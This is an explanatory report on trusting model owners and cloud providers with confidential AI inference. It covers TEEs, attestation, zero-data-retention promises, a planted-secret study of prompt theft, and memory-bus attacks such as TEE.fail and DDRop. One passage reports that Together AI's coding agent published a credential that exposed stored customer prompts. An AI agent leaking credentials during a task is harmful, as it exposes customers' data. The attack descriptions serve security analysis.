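# Trusting the model owner or the service provider when AI processes confidential data

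## Who handles a prompt, and what a protected environment does

Confidential inference means running an AI model inside protected hardware so that the people who operate the computers cannot read what the model processes. Inference is the use of a trained model to compute an answer to a prompt. Organisations have long encrypted data while it travels over a network and sits on a disk, but data in use is harder to protect. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that a running program keeps its data in readable form in memory, where the operating system and anyone with privileged access to the machine can see it. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect this data.

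Software inside the protected hardware still has to read a prompt to answer it, and some company wrote that software. Must the owner of the data trust that company, or can the owner check the software instead?

### The hospital, the lab and the cloud company

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise a patient's record. The AI lab that trained and owns the model has no data centre, so the model runs on a cloud company's machines. *Confidential Inference Systems*, a June 2025 paper by the AI security firm Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, provides names for these three parties.

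The hospital is the data owner because the prompts, files and answers belong to it. The lab is the model owner, the organisation that holds the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and its architecture (the layout of the calculation). The model owner is usually whoever trained the model, though a firm that adapts somebody else's model with its proprietary data may count as the owner instead. The cloud company is the service provider.

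A service provider can rent out machines, with storage, private networks and key management, on which the lab builds its own service. Or it can sell a ready-made inference service, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft's Azure AI services, to which customers send their prompts. The choice affects who controls the serving code, meaning the software that receives prompts, runs the model on them and returns answers. Whoever writes, configures and runs that code is the model operator. A lab that rents machines is normally its own model operator. The cloud company may be the operator of a ready-made service, and a third firm can be the operator in either case.

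Pattern Labs and Anthropic have no separate name for the model operator, but in practice the work is divided. The chipmaker NVIDIA has published an architecture for running a model provider's software on an enterprise customer's side. It lists four roles: model provider, data owner, platform operator and software supplier. The platform operator runs the hardware, networking and monitoring, and the software supplier provides the runtime and the tools for checking it.

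Some research treats the model owner and the cloud provider as one party. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), the cloud provider also holds the model, so the threat model has only a cloud and a client. That simplification is reasonable for some services, but it excludes the case where the hospital trusts the cloud company but not the lab.

The hospital wants to hide the record and the summary from both the lab and the cloud company. The lab wants to hide its weights and architecture from both the hospital and the cloud company, because anyone who copied them would have the model. The cloud company has no secret of its own at stake, but it wants to be able to assure its two customers that it cannot see theirs. For design purposes, Pattern Labs and Anthropic let each party treat the other two as attackers.

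A system can protect the model without protecting the data, and vice versa. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gives both aims as the motive for confidential inference, which is meant to keep weights from cloud operators and inputs from model providers. But a cloud company could run an AI lab's model in protected hardware and still decrypt every hospital request before passing it to that hardware. This would protect the weights but expose the patient records to the cloud company. A hospital therefore can't conclude from the label "confidential inference" alone that its data is protected.

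### Why the model needs readable data

A language model computes its answer by passing the input through many layers of arithmetic, mostly multiplications of large matrices that combine the input with the model's weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. Ordinary arithmetic needs the actual values of both the input and the weights, so both must be unencrypted in the same place during the computation.

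A prompt may be readable in more than one place. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, the company's post about the joint paper, describes two servers that handle it. One receives the request and turns the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model works with, and the other runs the model. The post describes protection only for the server that runs the model, though Anthropic calls the security of the first server equally important, and a hospital would need both protected.

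Fully homomorphic encryption could, in principle, let the cloud company process the record without being able to read it. The hospital would encrypt the record under its own key, the cloud company's machines would compute on the encrypted data, and the hospital would decrypt the result. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) says that unless someone breaks the cryptography, the computation reveals nothing about the inputs, outputs or intermediate values to the computer running it. If this were practical for large models, the trust problem would mostly disappear, because the lab's code would have no readable record to leak.

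The drawback is how much computation the arithmetic requires. CKKS, the scheme that researchers mostly use for language models, can only add and multiply, so every other function in the model has to be approximated by a polynomial, which adds more multiplications. Each multiplication also uses up part of a budget built into the encrypted number. When the budget runs out, the machine must restore it by bootstrapping, which Park, Park and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* as the most computationally demanding component of the scheme.

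Pattern Labs and Anthropic dismissed the technique in a 2025 footnote as too immature for the scale and speed that inference needs. It has improved a good deal since. In January 2026 Park and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, on prompts of 4,096 tokens, of which only the last 128 were encrypted. Reading the prompt took 85 seconds on eight graphics processors (GPUs), and each token of the answer took another 33 seconds. By November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had cut the time to read 128 encrypted tokens with the slightly larger Llama-3-8B to between 22 and 41 seconds on eight GPUs, depending on the type of GPU. 128 tokens is about a hundred words, which is short for a patient record.

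The fastest system so far is Bel-0, which the Belgian start-up Belfort released as a research preview on November 30, 2026. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, reports that it runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight of NVIDIA's B200 processors, begins to answer within five seconds and then produces about two tokens a second. Le Fil IA's *Belfort Labs dévoile Bel-0, un prototype de chatbot chiffré* (2026), an automated French summary of a WIRED article, reports that the system is about 70 times slower than an ordinary language model and more than 600 times as expensive, and that some of its answers are partly or wholly wrong. De Poorter writes that only the user holds the key to the answer. But according to Le Fil IA, the public demonstration uses a single key stored on Belfort's server, which would let the company decrypt conversations, so anyone who tries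 it is for now trusting Belfort.

*SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a review of 20 such systems, estimates that encrypted inference takes roughly ten thousand times as long as ordinary inference. It also found that only a fifth of the systems ran a standard, unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted. Bel-0 appears to have narrowed the gap in speed, but with a model of 8 billion weights, a small fraction of the size of the largest ones. Protected hardware slows inference far less. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Hazy Research at Stanford, reports that encrypting the traffic and running the whole inference inside protected hardware added less than 1% to response times, for a model of 32 billion weights and inputs of about 8,000 tokens. That was an unaudited academic prototype, but the difference from homomorphic encryption is so large that the exact figure hardly matters.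 A hospital that wants a capable model today will have to let somebody's software process the record unencrypted.

### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host machine's software cannot read. It can hold a single program or an entire virtual machine. The processor encrypts the memory with keys it generates internally and never releases, so a cloud administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. The hardware also switches off the debugging features that engineers normally use to watch a program run. Language models run on GPUs, so the protection has to cover them too. In Cohere's service, the GPU runs in its own confidential mode and connects to the main processor over an encrypted link.

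Isolation alone would not help the hospital much. It keeps the cloud company's staff from seeing into the TEE, but the hospital cannot see in either, and a dishonest operator could put any program it liked behind the wall. The hospital needs evidence of what is inside before it sends anything. Two further pieces supply it. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the TEE, a short fingerprint that comes out different if anyone changes even one byte. An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which measured software is running. The hospital's request then goes through five steps:

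1. Load: the cloud company's machine starts a TEE and loads the serving code into it.
2. Hash: the hardware measures the software stage by stage as it starts up, from the boot process through the operating system to the serving code itself.
3. Sign: the hardware signs the measurements with a key that traces back to one the manufacturer built into the chip. The signed statement also contains a fresh public key, whose private half exists only inside the TEE.
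4. Check: the hospital's software, or a verification service acting for it, confirms that the signature comes from genuine hardware and compares the measurements with the values it expects. If they do not match, it refuses the connection.
5. Send: the hospital's software encrypts the record with the public key from the attestation. Only the TEE can decrypt it, and the summary comes back encrypted as well.

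The lab can use the same check to protect its weights, by having a key server release the decryption key only to a TEE whose attestation the server accepts.

All this assumes that the hardware is sound and that nobody has stolen its signing keys. Even then, the five steps don't show that the patient's record stays private, because a hash identifies a piece of software without describing what it does. If the lab's serving code saves a copy of every record to a log that the lab's engineers can read, the hardware will still measure that code correctly and sign the measurement. If the lab also told the hospital which measurement to expect, the check will pass. It will confirm only that the lab is running the code it said it would run, and that code will save the patient's record to the log.

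### Whom the hospital relies on

The hospital wants to know whether the serving code has the property of containment, which means that data inside the system is used only for inference and is not saved, copied or sent out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this as a matter of auditing. If the data owner can confirm that the workload is the inference system and can audit how its data flows through it, it can verify confidentiality for itself, on the basis of the service provider's guarantees. If it cannot, the data may still be safe, but the data owner, in the paper's words, "must explicitly trust the model owner" as well as the service provider.

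The paper's heading calls this audit requirement "optional", but the matching requirement for the lab is mandatory. The model owner must be able to confirm which workload reads its weights and audit the path they take. The difference has an innocent explanation, since a hospital can choose to trust a lab and many will. Still, a system can satisfy the paper's basic definition of confidential data while the hospital has only the lab's word about what happens to its records. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) announced the paper with the promise of cloud AI services in which "no party needs to trust another with their confidential information," but for the hospital that holds only if the system meets the optional requirement.

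"Trust" can mean anything from a vague good opinion to a technical dependence, so a narrower term helps. A relied-upon party is one whose dishonesty, carelessness or other failure could by itself expose the data. If two companies would have to collude before a record leaked, that alone would not make either of them a relied-upon party.

Mithril Security's *Trust model*, the documentation for a confidential AI service called BlindLlama, describes an ordinary AI service without a TEE as a stack, with the AI provider that supplies the software at the top, the cloud provider beneath it, and the hardware makers at the bottom. Parties higher in the stack are closer to the data, so Mithril Security ranks the AI provider as the biggest risk. In the hospital's case, the AI provider is the lab, which runs its own serving code. A TEE removes the cloud company's ordinary means of reading the record,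 leaving the hospital to rely on the guarantees behind the hardware. It doesn't protect the record from the lab unless the hospital, or someone it chooses, can audit the lab's code.

A lab may have reasons not to let users inspect the program inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that program to be open to inspection, with only the weights and the user's data kept secret, but NVIDIA lists the serving code among the things a model provider needs to protect. If the code is secret, a hospital can check that the right program is running but has no way to find out what the program does.

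## Relying on promises alone

An ordinary AI service gives the hospital no attestation to check, so the patient's record stays private only if the service provider keeps the promise in its contract.

### Zero data retention

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to keep prompts or answers after it has served a request. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers it as a setting on its Bedrock service. When the setting is on, AWS promises not to write request or response data to durable storage or share it with the model provider.

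A promise of zero data retention (ZDR) covers only storage. Under ZDR the provider keeps no archive, so someone who breaks in next month should find nothing from today. An intruder already on the machine could still copy a record while the model is processing it.

The promise may also have exceptions. Under the August 2026 terms in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days if an automated classifier flags it, although eligible customers can ask for full zero data retention.

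### A cloud company that hosts the lab's model

A cloud company can also promise to keep the model owner away from the data. For each model provider, Amazon runs a separate "model deployment account" in every region where Bedrock is available. After the lab delivers its model, Amazon copies the lab's software, including its inference code, into that account. The lab has no access to the account, so AWS concludes that the lab has no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and answers. The hospital then relies on Amazon instead of the lab, and must also trust Amazon to stop the lab's code from sending anything out.

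In June 2026 this separation ended for Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers could use these models only if their prompts and outputs were sent to Anthropic, which would keep the data for 30 days and could have people review it. The security research firm Securosis quotes Amazon's warning that after opting in "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary." Securosis attributes the requirement to Anthropic, which presented it as a way to catch new kinds of attack on the models. Earlier Claude models kept their old terms, and according to AWS's *Data retention*, an account set to zero data retention (ZDR) cannot use a model that requires retention.

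The terms seem to have partly reverted since then. By July, Anthropic was telling Bedrock and Google Cloud customers that the retained data stays with the cloud company. Amazon's August terms provide for automated abuse detection on all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with retention of up to 30 days. Anthropic still requires retention by default for these models on every platform. A hospital that had chosen Bedrock in May to keep its records from Anthropic would have had to follow these changes or stay with an older model.

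Some large customers demand assurances about data handling or limit which models their employees may use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which relays a September report by The Information.

Two more arrangements are possible when a lab publishes its weights, because other companies can then run the model themselves. A company that sells access to such a model may run the weights on its own machines, or it may pass each request on to the lab. Who can read the prompt depends on the route:

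| Where the hospital sends the prompt | Who can read it | What the contract promises |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own service | The lab, and the cloud company if the lab rents ordinary machines | No retention, if the contract includes ZDR |
| A cloud platform that hosts the lab's model | The cloud company | No access for the lab, unless the model's terms require sharing |
| A company that runs published weights itself | That company and any cloud company it rents from | The company's own retention policy; the lab has no part in it |
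| A reseller that forwards requests to the lab | The reseller and the lab | The reseller's policy, which may not bind the lab |

An aggregator, which takes requests through one account and distributes them among many inference companies, adds another reader to any of these routes.

Amazon's June change was at least public, since customers had to opt in. A secret breach would be hard to detect from outside. If a provider kept prompts it had promised to delete, or forwarded them to a company the hospital had never heard of, the hospital would still get its summary. It would learn of the breach only if an insider or auditor reported it, or if information from the prompt appeared somewhere it should not be.

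### Two million prompts with planted secrets

From July to November 2026, a team at the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos tested such promises by planting data that would reveal a leak if it turned up elsewhere. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the team sent about two million prompts to AI services and found that three providers had been breached, prompts had been stolen and zero data retention (ZDR) settings had been disregarded.

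In *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026), the planted secrets were AWS keys, hostnames, web links and passwords that existed nowhere else. The AWS keys belonged to an empty account, so a thief who tried one could take nothing. Because each secret was unique, the team could trace any use of it to the prompt that had contained it, then look up which service had received that prompt, when, and with what privacy setting.

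The strength of the evidence depends on the kind of secret. Trying to log in with somebody else's key is clearly misuse. A visit to a link is weaker evidence because security software opens links automatically, so the visit shows only that some system extracted the link, not that a person read the prompt. A single login attempt or visit also doesn't show which company on the route lost the data, since every company that relays a prompt sees all of it.

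At least three inference providers had intruders, the first since mid-July, and none of them knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) gives the most detail on the largest case. During a few short periods in late October, the researchers sent one provider a couple of hundred AWS keys as bait, each in a single request. The thief got all of these requests, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the thief must have been copying traffic where it first arrived. In some cases, the thief was trying the keys within hours, looking through storage and password vaults and attempting to create new accounts to keep access. The provider was also handling real customers' requests at the time, and Dragos thinks the thief almost certainly copied those too.

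At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests had carried the ZDR flag. Moore noted that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside. An intruder can copy prompts as they arrive, even if the provider never stores them, so the thefts don't prove that those providers broke their promise.

Together AI, a US inference company, disclosed on November 21 that an outsider had downloaded stored samples of its customers' prompts. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that Together had collected the samples for software testing and kept them in a private repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential that opened the repository. The download included five credentials that security researchers had planted. Deleting the prompts after use would have prevented the leak.

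Other people read prompts without breaking into any system. They sold access to models on an inference marketplace, which sends each request to whoever offers the model at the lowest price. They undercut the competition, turned on request logging and collected the requests that came through. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand, then tried several of the planted AWS keys from the same computer. One of those keys had reached the marketplace through a separate routing service, which was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling its customers. The service has told Dragos that it stopped. The team traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems they could not identify.

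### How prompts reached MiniMax through other companies

The clearest failure of ZDR involved a Chinese AI lab. Between July and October, its systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos had sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection", so the flag gave very little protection. The higher rate for flagged prompts does not necessarily mean that the flag attracted attention, because those prompts may have gone to a different mix of models.

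Dragos at first withheld the lab's name. On November 26 Reuters reported that it was MiniMax, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026).

Prompts sent to US companies that resell MiniMax's models set off the same link-fetching program. This matters to anyone who picks a US host to use a Chinese model without sending data to its maker. If the US companies were running the published weights on their own machines, something in their serving software was passing prompts to MiniMax, and independent hosting would be much less safe than it looks. If they were forwarding the requests to MiniMax, then MiniMax was running the model, and customers were wrong about where their prompts went.

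The evidence suggests that other companies forwarded requests to MiniMax. OpenRouter, a large aggregator whose customers had sent requests to MiniMax's models, began emailing its paying customers on November 21. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026), a Korean account of the email, reports that Atlas Cloud, Novita and StreamLake had told OpenRouter that they passed MiniMax requests on to MiniMax. Somebody opened the links 40 to 130 hours after the requests, whether a request had gone to MiniMax directly or through one of these three companies. When the researcher ran the same test on other models at the same companies, nobody opened the links, with one exception. MiniMax's notice, published on November 24, also describes the affected traffic as forwarded requests.

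So the study has not shown a leak from a company that ran MiniMax's weights independently. Some uncertainty remains, because Dragos did not name the US resellers in its write-up, and they may not be the three companies in OpenRouter's email. OpenRouter also relied on what the companies had told it. Its public statement, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), lists technical checks for forwarding to third parties as still in progress.

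A careful customer could easily have missed the forwarding. In June 2026, Opper, which sells access to many companies' models through one account, listed Novita in its catalogue as a third-party host of MiniMax's open weights. That may have been true of some MiniMax models at the time, but a customer who relied on the catalogue would have expected all MiniMax requests sent to Novita to stay there. Novita has since published a privacy notice about these requests.

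MiniMax has given two explanations. The first, which reached OpenRouter through StreamLake, was that MiniMax had content moderation switched on at its endpoints until October 22 and then switched to ZDR. In the notice of November 24, as *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises it, MiniMax attributed the visits to a security monitoring system that had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and opened some of them automatically. OpenRouter had identified some of those requests as ZDR. MiniMax wrote that it had deleted the stored links and disabled the mechanism on the forwarding routes it had confirmed. It also wrote that, apart from the visits to the links, it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

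Automatic scanning could plausibly explain most of the visits. The delay of two days or more would be odd for a real-time filter, but it fits a system that logs links and opens them later. Even if scanning is the explanation, MiniMax would still have kept part of what customers sent under a no-retention setting.

Two other observations are harder to explain this way. Twenty-four days after the team sent one prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link. The Hacker News takes this to mean that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. A log of extracted links would also have contained the whole link, so the post doesn't prove this, but it does suggest that the link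 had reached people as well as a scanner. Then, after the link-fetching stopped on October 22, somebody on a different cloud began trying to download private code repositories that the prompts had mentioned. This happened only for this lab's models. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which relays the Reuters report, notes that MiniMax did not comment on either observation.

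OpenRouter removed three unnamed providers from its platform and withdrew ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's entry point for one model. It included some endpoints as a precaution, so the total is not a count of broken promises. It notified customers who might be affected and will require assurances and validation before restoring an endpoint's eligibility. OpenRouter reported no breach of its own systems and, in its email, attributed the problem to MiniMax and the companies that had forwarded the requests. Atlas Cloud stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and advised users of three MiniMax models to treat any secret they had submitted as exposed.

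OpenRouter's list of provider notices also includes one from Phala, which sells inference inside TEEs and whose breach had technical causes of its own.

### Leaks that planted secrets miss

Dragos could detect only those who acted on what they read. An employee who browsed stored prompts out of curiosity, or a company that trained a model on them, would not try a planted key or open a planted link. A patient's record usually contains no keys or links, and a thief could sell it without touching any system that Dragos was watching. A hospital can therefore conclude from the near-clean result for other models at Atlas Cloud, Novita and StreamLake that almost nobody opened the planted links, but the companies may still have kept the prompts.

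The study also can't show how common such leaks are across the industry. Two million is the number of prompts, and the number of providers matters more for that estimate. Three breaches is a minimum for the services Dragos tested, and the figure of more than half applies to one lab over four months. A hospital whose provider was not tested has learned nothing specific about that provider.

OpenRouter is adapting the method to run such tests continually. That should catch careless thieves and automatic link-fetchers sooner, but a provider that secretly stores every prompt and never touches the bait would still pass.

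## The service provider's guarantees and where they break

A TEE is supposed to let the hospital check what the service provider would otherwise only promise in a contract. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out some guarantees the provider must keep for this check to work. The hardware must isolate and encrypt the TEE's memory, the attestations must be honest, decryption keys must go only to attested software, and the provider's own staff should have restricted access. The hospital can check part of this by verifying a hardware signature, but for the rest it must rely on an outside audit or the provider's word.

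### Isolated and encrypted memory

The TEE's isolation has to hold even against the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Software alone can't enforce this, because an administrator who can install a module that isolates memory can also install one that bypasses it. Processor makers therefore build the isolation into the chip. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Protecting a whole virtual machine is easier for developers, but Chrapek, Copik and colleagues point out in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) that the customer then has to trust an entire operating system inside the protected area instead of a thin layer.

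The hospital can partly check this guarantee with a hardware-signed attestation. A valid attestation is evidence that the TEE is genuine, but it doesn't show how well the TEE's isolation works. For that, the hospital depends on the chip maker's design and on the researchers who try to break it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic count Amazon's Nitro system among the hardware technologies. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, disagrees, arguing that Nitro lacks the memory encryption and hardware isolation that Intel and AMD provide. On that view, a Nitro customer relies on Amazon for isolation.

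### Honest attestation

The service provider must also guarantee that nobody has copied the signing key and that the hardware measures software correctly. Otherwise someone could forge an attestation and the hospital's check would still pass. The check consists of verifying a signature, but the three largest clouds differ in who signs and what the signature covers. The Ritual essay compares them:

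| Service | Whose signature the hospital verifies | Does it show who holds the machine? | What the hospital cannot check for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud virtual machines with TDX | Intel's | No | What Google's start-up firmware does, because Google has not published the source code |
| Azure virtual machines with TDX | Intel's for a layer of Microsoft software, and Microsoft's for the customer's software above it | Yes | Whether Microsoft's running layer matches the source code it has published |
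| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Amazon's | Yes | Amazon's own layer beneath the enclave |

On Azure and AWS, part of what looks like a hardware check is a statement signed by the service provider. Google's virtual machines avoid this, but their attestations contain nothing from Google, so someone could run Google's published firmware file on a machine at home and get an attestation that looks just like one from a Google data centre. Google's separate service for packaged programs, Confidential Space, does add a Google signature.

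A signature also covers only what the hardware measured. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware, and these tables can contain small programs that run with access to the machine's private memory. According to the essay, Google publishes no signed reference values for the tables, so a customer has nothing to compare them with. A dishonest host could use them to get code into the TEE without changing the firmware measurement. The security company Edgeless Systems has reproduced such an attack on an AMD server, though not on Google's cloud.

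### How a key reaches the TEE

The lab keeps its weights encrypted in storage, and the hospital may do the same with its files. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, a key server releases the decryption key to an attested TEE in five steps:

1. The TEE generates a fresh key pair and gets a signed attestation containing the public half, as it would for a prompt.
2. The TEE sends the attestation to the key server over an encrypted connection. Programs that the cloud company runs on the same machine relay the traffic but cannot read it.
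3. The key server verifies the signature and compares the measurements with its policy, which lists the software that may have the key.
4. If they match, the key server encrypts the data key with the TEE's public key and sends it back.
5. The TEE decrypts the data key with its private key, then uses the data key to decrypt the weights or files.

Someone who copies the reply at step 4 can't use it without the private key. If someone alters the serving code, the key server refuses at step 3.

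The lab has to keep the policy up to date. If it finds a flaw in an old version of the serving code but leaves that version on the list, an attacker can start the old version, get a genuine attestation for it, and obtain the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave".

The hardware signature protects the key server against a fake TEE, but it doesn't protect anyone against the server's operator, who can change the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to put the server when it holds a key for the lab's weights, and the same reasoning applies to a key for the hospital's files.

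The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient because it may already support attestation. But the cloud company could bypass the policy, and an attacker who took over the customer's administrator account could edit it. Running a key server on the customer's own machine removes these two risks, but the customer must then build a server that validates attestations correctly, which is hard. A key server inside the TEE never has to release the key outside the protected area. However, some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key may last only while the TEE is running.

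NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that confidential computing does not cover. A hospital that leaves its keys in the cloud provider's service must therefore trust the provider to protect them from such an administrator, even though the TEE that receives them has a valid hardware signature.

### Where the encryption ends

An ordinary prompt needs no key server, but it matters who decrypts the prompt at the other end.

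If the encryption ends at the service provider, the TEE protects the lab's weights but not the hospital's record. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that re-encrypting the prompt between the provider and the TEE would be pointless because the provider has already had access to it.

If the encryption ends inside the TEE, the cloud company's machines pass along data they can't read. The hospital's software must then check the attestation before it sends anything, because an ordinary web connection confirms only that the server belongs to whoever controls the web address. If a hospital can use a "confidential" service without verifying an attestation, the encryption probably ends at the provider.

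Even a careful client can send the record to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with the usual encryption for web connections. The protocol establishes what software is running but not which machine it is running on. An attacker could divert a connection so that the client verified a legitimate server but encrypted its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The weakness affects systems in use, including the one Meta built for AI features in WhatsApp.

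### The provider's own staff

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat restricted access for the provider's staff as an optional guarantee. A cloud company can leave out the management programs it normally installs inside customers' virtual machines. It can also limit who uses the administrative interfaces for shutting down, copying or reconfiguring those machines.

Hardware signatures don't cover how a company manages its staff. Amazon says it designed Nitro to give its operators no access, and it repeats this in its service terms, which makes it a contractual promise. Outsiders can hardly check such a claim, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2023 review of Nitro by the security consultancy NCC Group. The review is better evidence than a promise alone, but it covers the design at one point in time. The hospital still has to assume that Amazon built today's machines to that design and runs them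 accordingly.

The staff also keep some powers that no TEE removes. According to NVIDIA's document, the platform operator can switch the machine off, block its network connection or refuse to start it. This would interrupt the hospital's work but would not expose any records.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

The processor's TEE does not automatically cover a GPU, which is a separate chip with its own memory. Without further protection, the patient's record would leave the protected area whenever the processor sent it to the GPU.

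One way to close this gap is to attach an ordinary GPU to the processor's TEE and prevent all other software from using it. The data still crosses the connection unencrypted, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight". The alternative is a GPU with its own TEE, such as NVIDIA's H100. The processor's TEE decrypts the record and encrypts it again for the GPU, which decrypts it in its private memory. In principle, the hospital could encrypt the record directly for the GPU. The processor would then only relay encrypted data and wouldn't need a TEE.

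The largest models need several GPUs, and the 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic doesn't cover the connections between GPUs. NVIDIA's newer B200 chips encrypt those connections. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a server with eight B200s and an Intel processor running TDX. The hardware encrypts the data travelling between the processor and each GPU, the commands that the processor sends, and the traffic among the GPUs. To check such a server, the hospital needs attestations for both the Intel processor and the GPUs, and it needs to know that the processor and GPUs belong to the same machine.

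### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same server with the protection on and off. With well-configured software, the protection reduced the output of MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With standard serving software, the loss could reach 30 to 40%.

The arithmetic on the GPU runs as fast as before, so the loss comes from communication. The encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor submits work to the GPU, and generating a single token can take about 180 submissions. In a synthetic test where the processor submitted each piece of work separately, the protection made every step take 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled all the pieces into one submission, the slowdown fell to 4%. Bundling doesn't help with the traffic among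 GPUs, so the loss was larger on eight GPUs than on four.

Other measurements are less favourable. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two smaller models on a single H100 in Google's cloud. At a fixed request rate, the unprotected machine produced 18 to 21% more tokens per second than the protected one, whose users waited 22 to 28% longer for the first token. The team, from Mozilla's Anonym, suggests reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity as a starting point. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of only 4 to 8% on the H100, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs.

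These studies used different GPUs, models and serving software, and Wang and colleagues didn't identify what caused their slowdown, so it is unclear how much of it tuning would recover. A hospital probably shouldn't count on a loss of only 1 to 3% unless its supplier has tuned the software. Even a 30% loss would be tiny compared with the slowdown from homomorphic encryption. Neither 2026 study tested whether the protection works.

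### TEE.fail

All these guarantees assume that nobody has tampered with the machine itself. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that breaks this assumption. *Poster*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that the attack works against Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory.

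The attack requires an interposer, a small piece of hardware between a memory module and its slot that lets the attacker observe the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of a setup like this at about $170,000, but the team built one for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. The physical part of the attack takes about three minutes. The attacker also has to control the operating system kernel, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

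Someone who can watch the encrypted memory of these server TEEs can learn secrets from it, contrary to what had been assumed. Encrypting the same data at the same location always gives the same result, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting anything. The team used this to work out secret keys. The older SGX design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel changed the encryption to protect up to a terabyte.

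One of the keys they recovered was the one an Intel machine uses to authenticate its attestations. They took it from a machine that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. With that key, they could sign an attestation for any software on any processor, even without a TEE. The Ritual essay reports that one forged attestation contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest level of trust.

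The forgery undermined GPU attestation as well. The team presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, without having to break NVIDIA's chip. A language model interface that used Phala's dstack toolkit then passed NVIDIA's check while running without any protection. A hospital that checked both attestations would have found both valid and sent its record to an unprotected machine.

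SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that Intel and AMD both published advisories, but neither promised a fix. Both companies consider physical attacks on the memory connection outside the scope of their TEEs' protection. Intel also told the researchers that no microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale, could change the memory encryption in current chips. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation.

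A chip maker may still fix a flaw it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that requires physical access. AMD considered it out of scope too but released firmware fixes in December 2025. The weakness behind TEE.fail is in the hardware, so it will probably remain for as long as the servers are in use.

### DDRop

TEE.fail could only observe memory, and its interposer had to slow the memory down, which an alert operator might notice. DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, works at full memory speed and can also change what the processor reads. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built the device from $159 worth of parts. It works against the server version of SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, again with DDR5 memory. The attacker needs control of the host's software and one short visit to install the device, and can do everything else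 remotely.

The missing property here was freshness, meaning the processor cannot check that the data in its encrypted memory is up to date. If a new value never reaches the memory, the old one still decrypts correctly and the processor uses it. Intel and AMD left out a freshness check so that the encryption could cover the large amounts of memory that cloud servers use.

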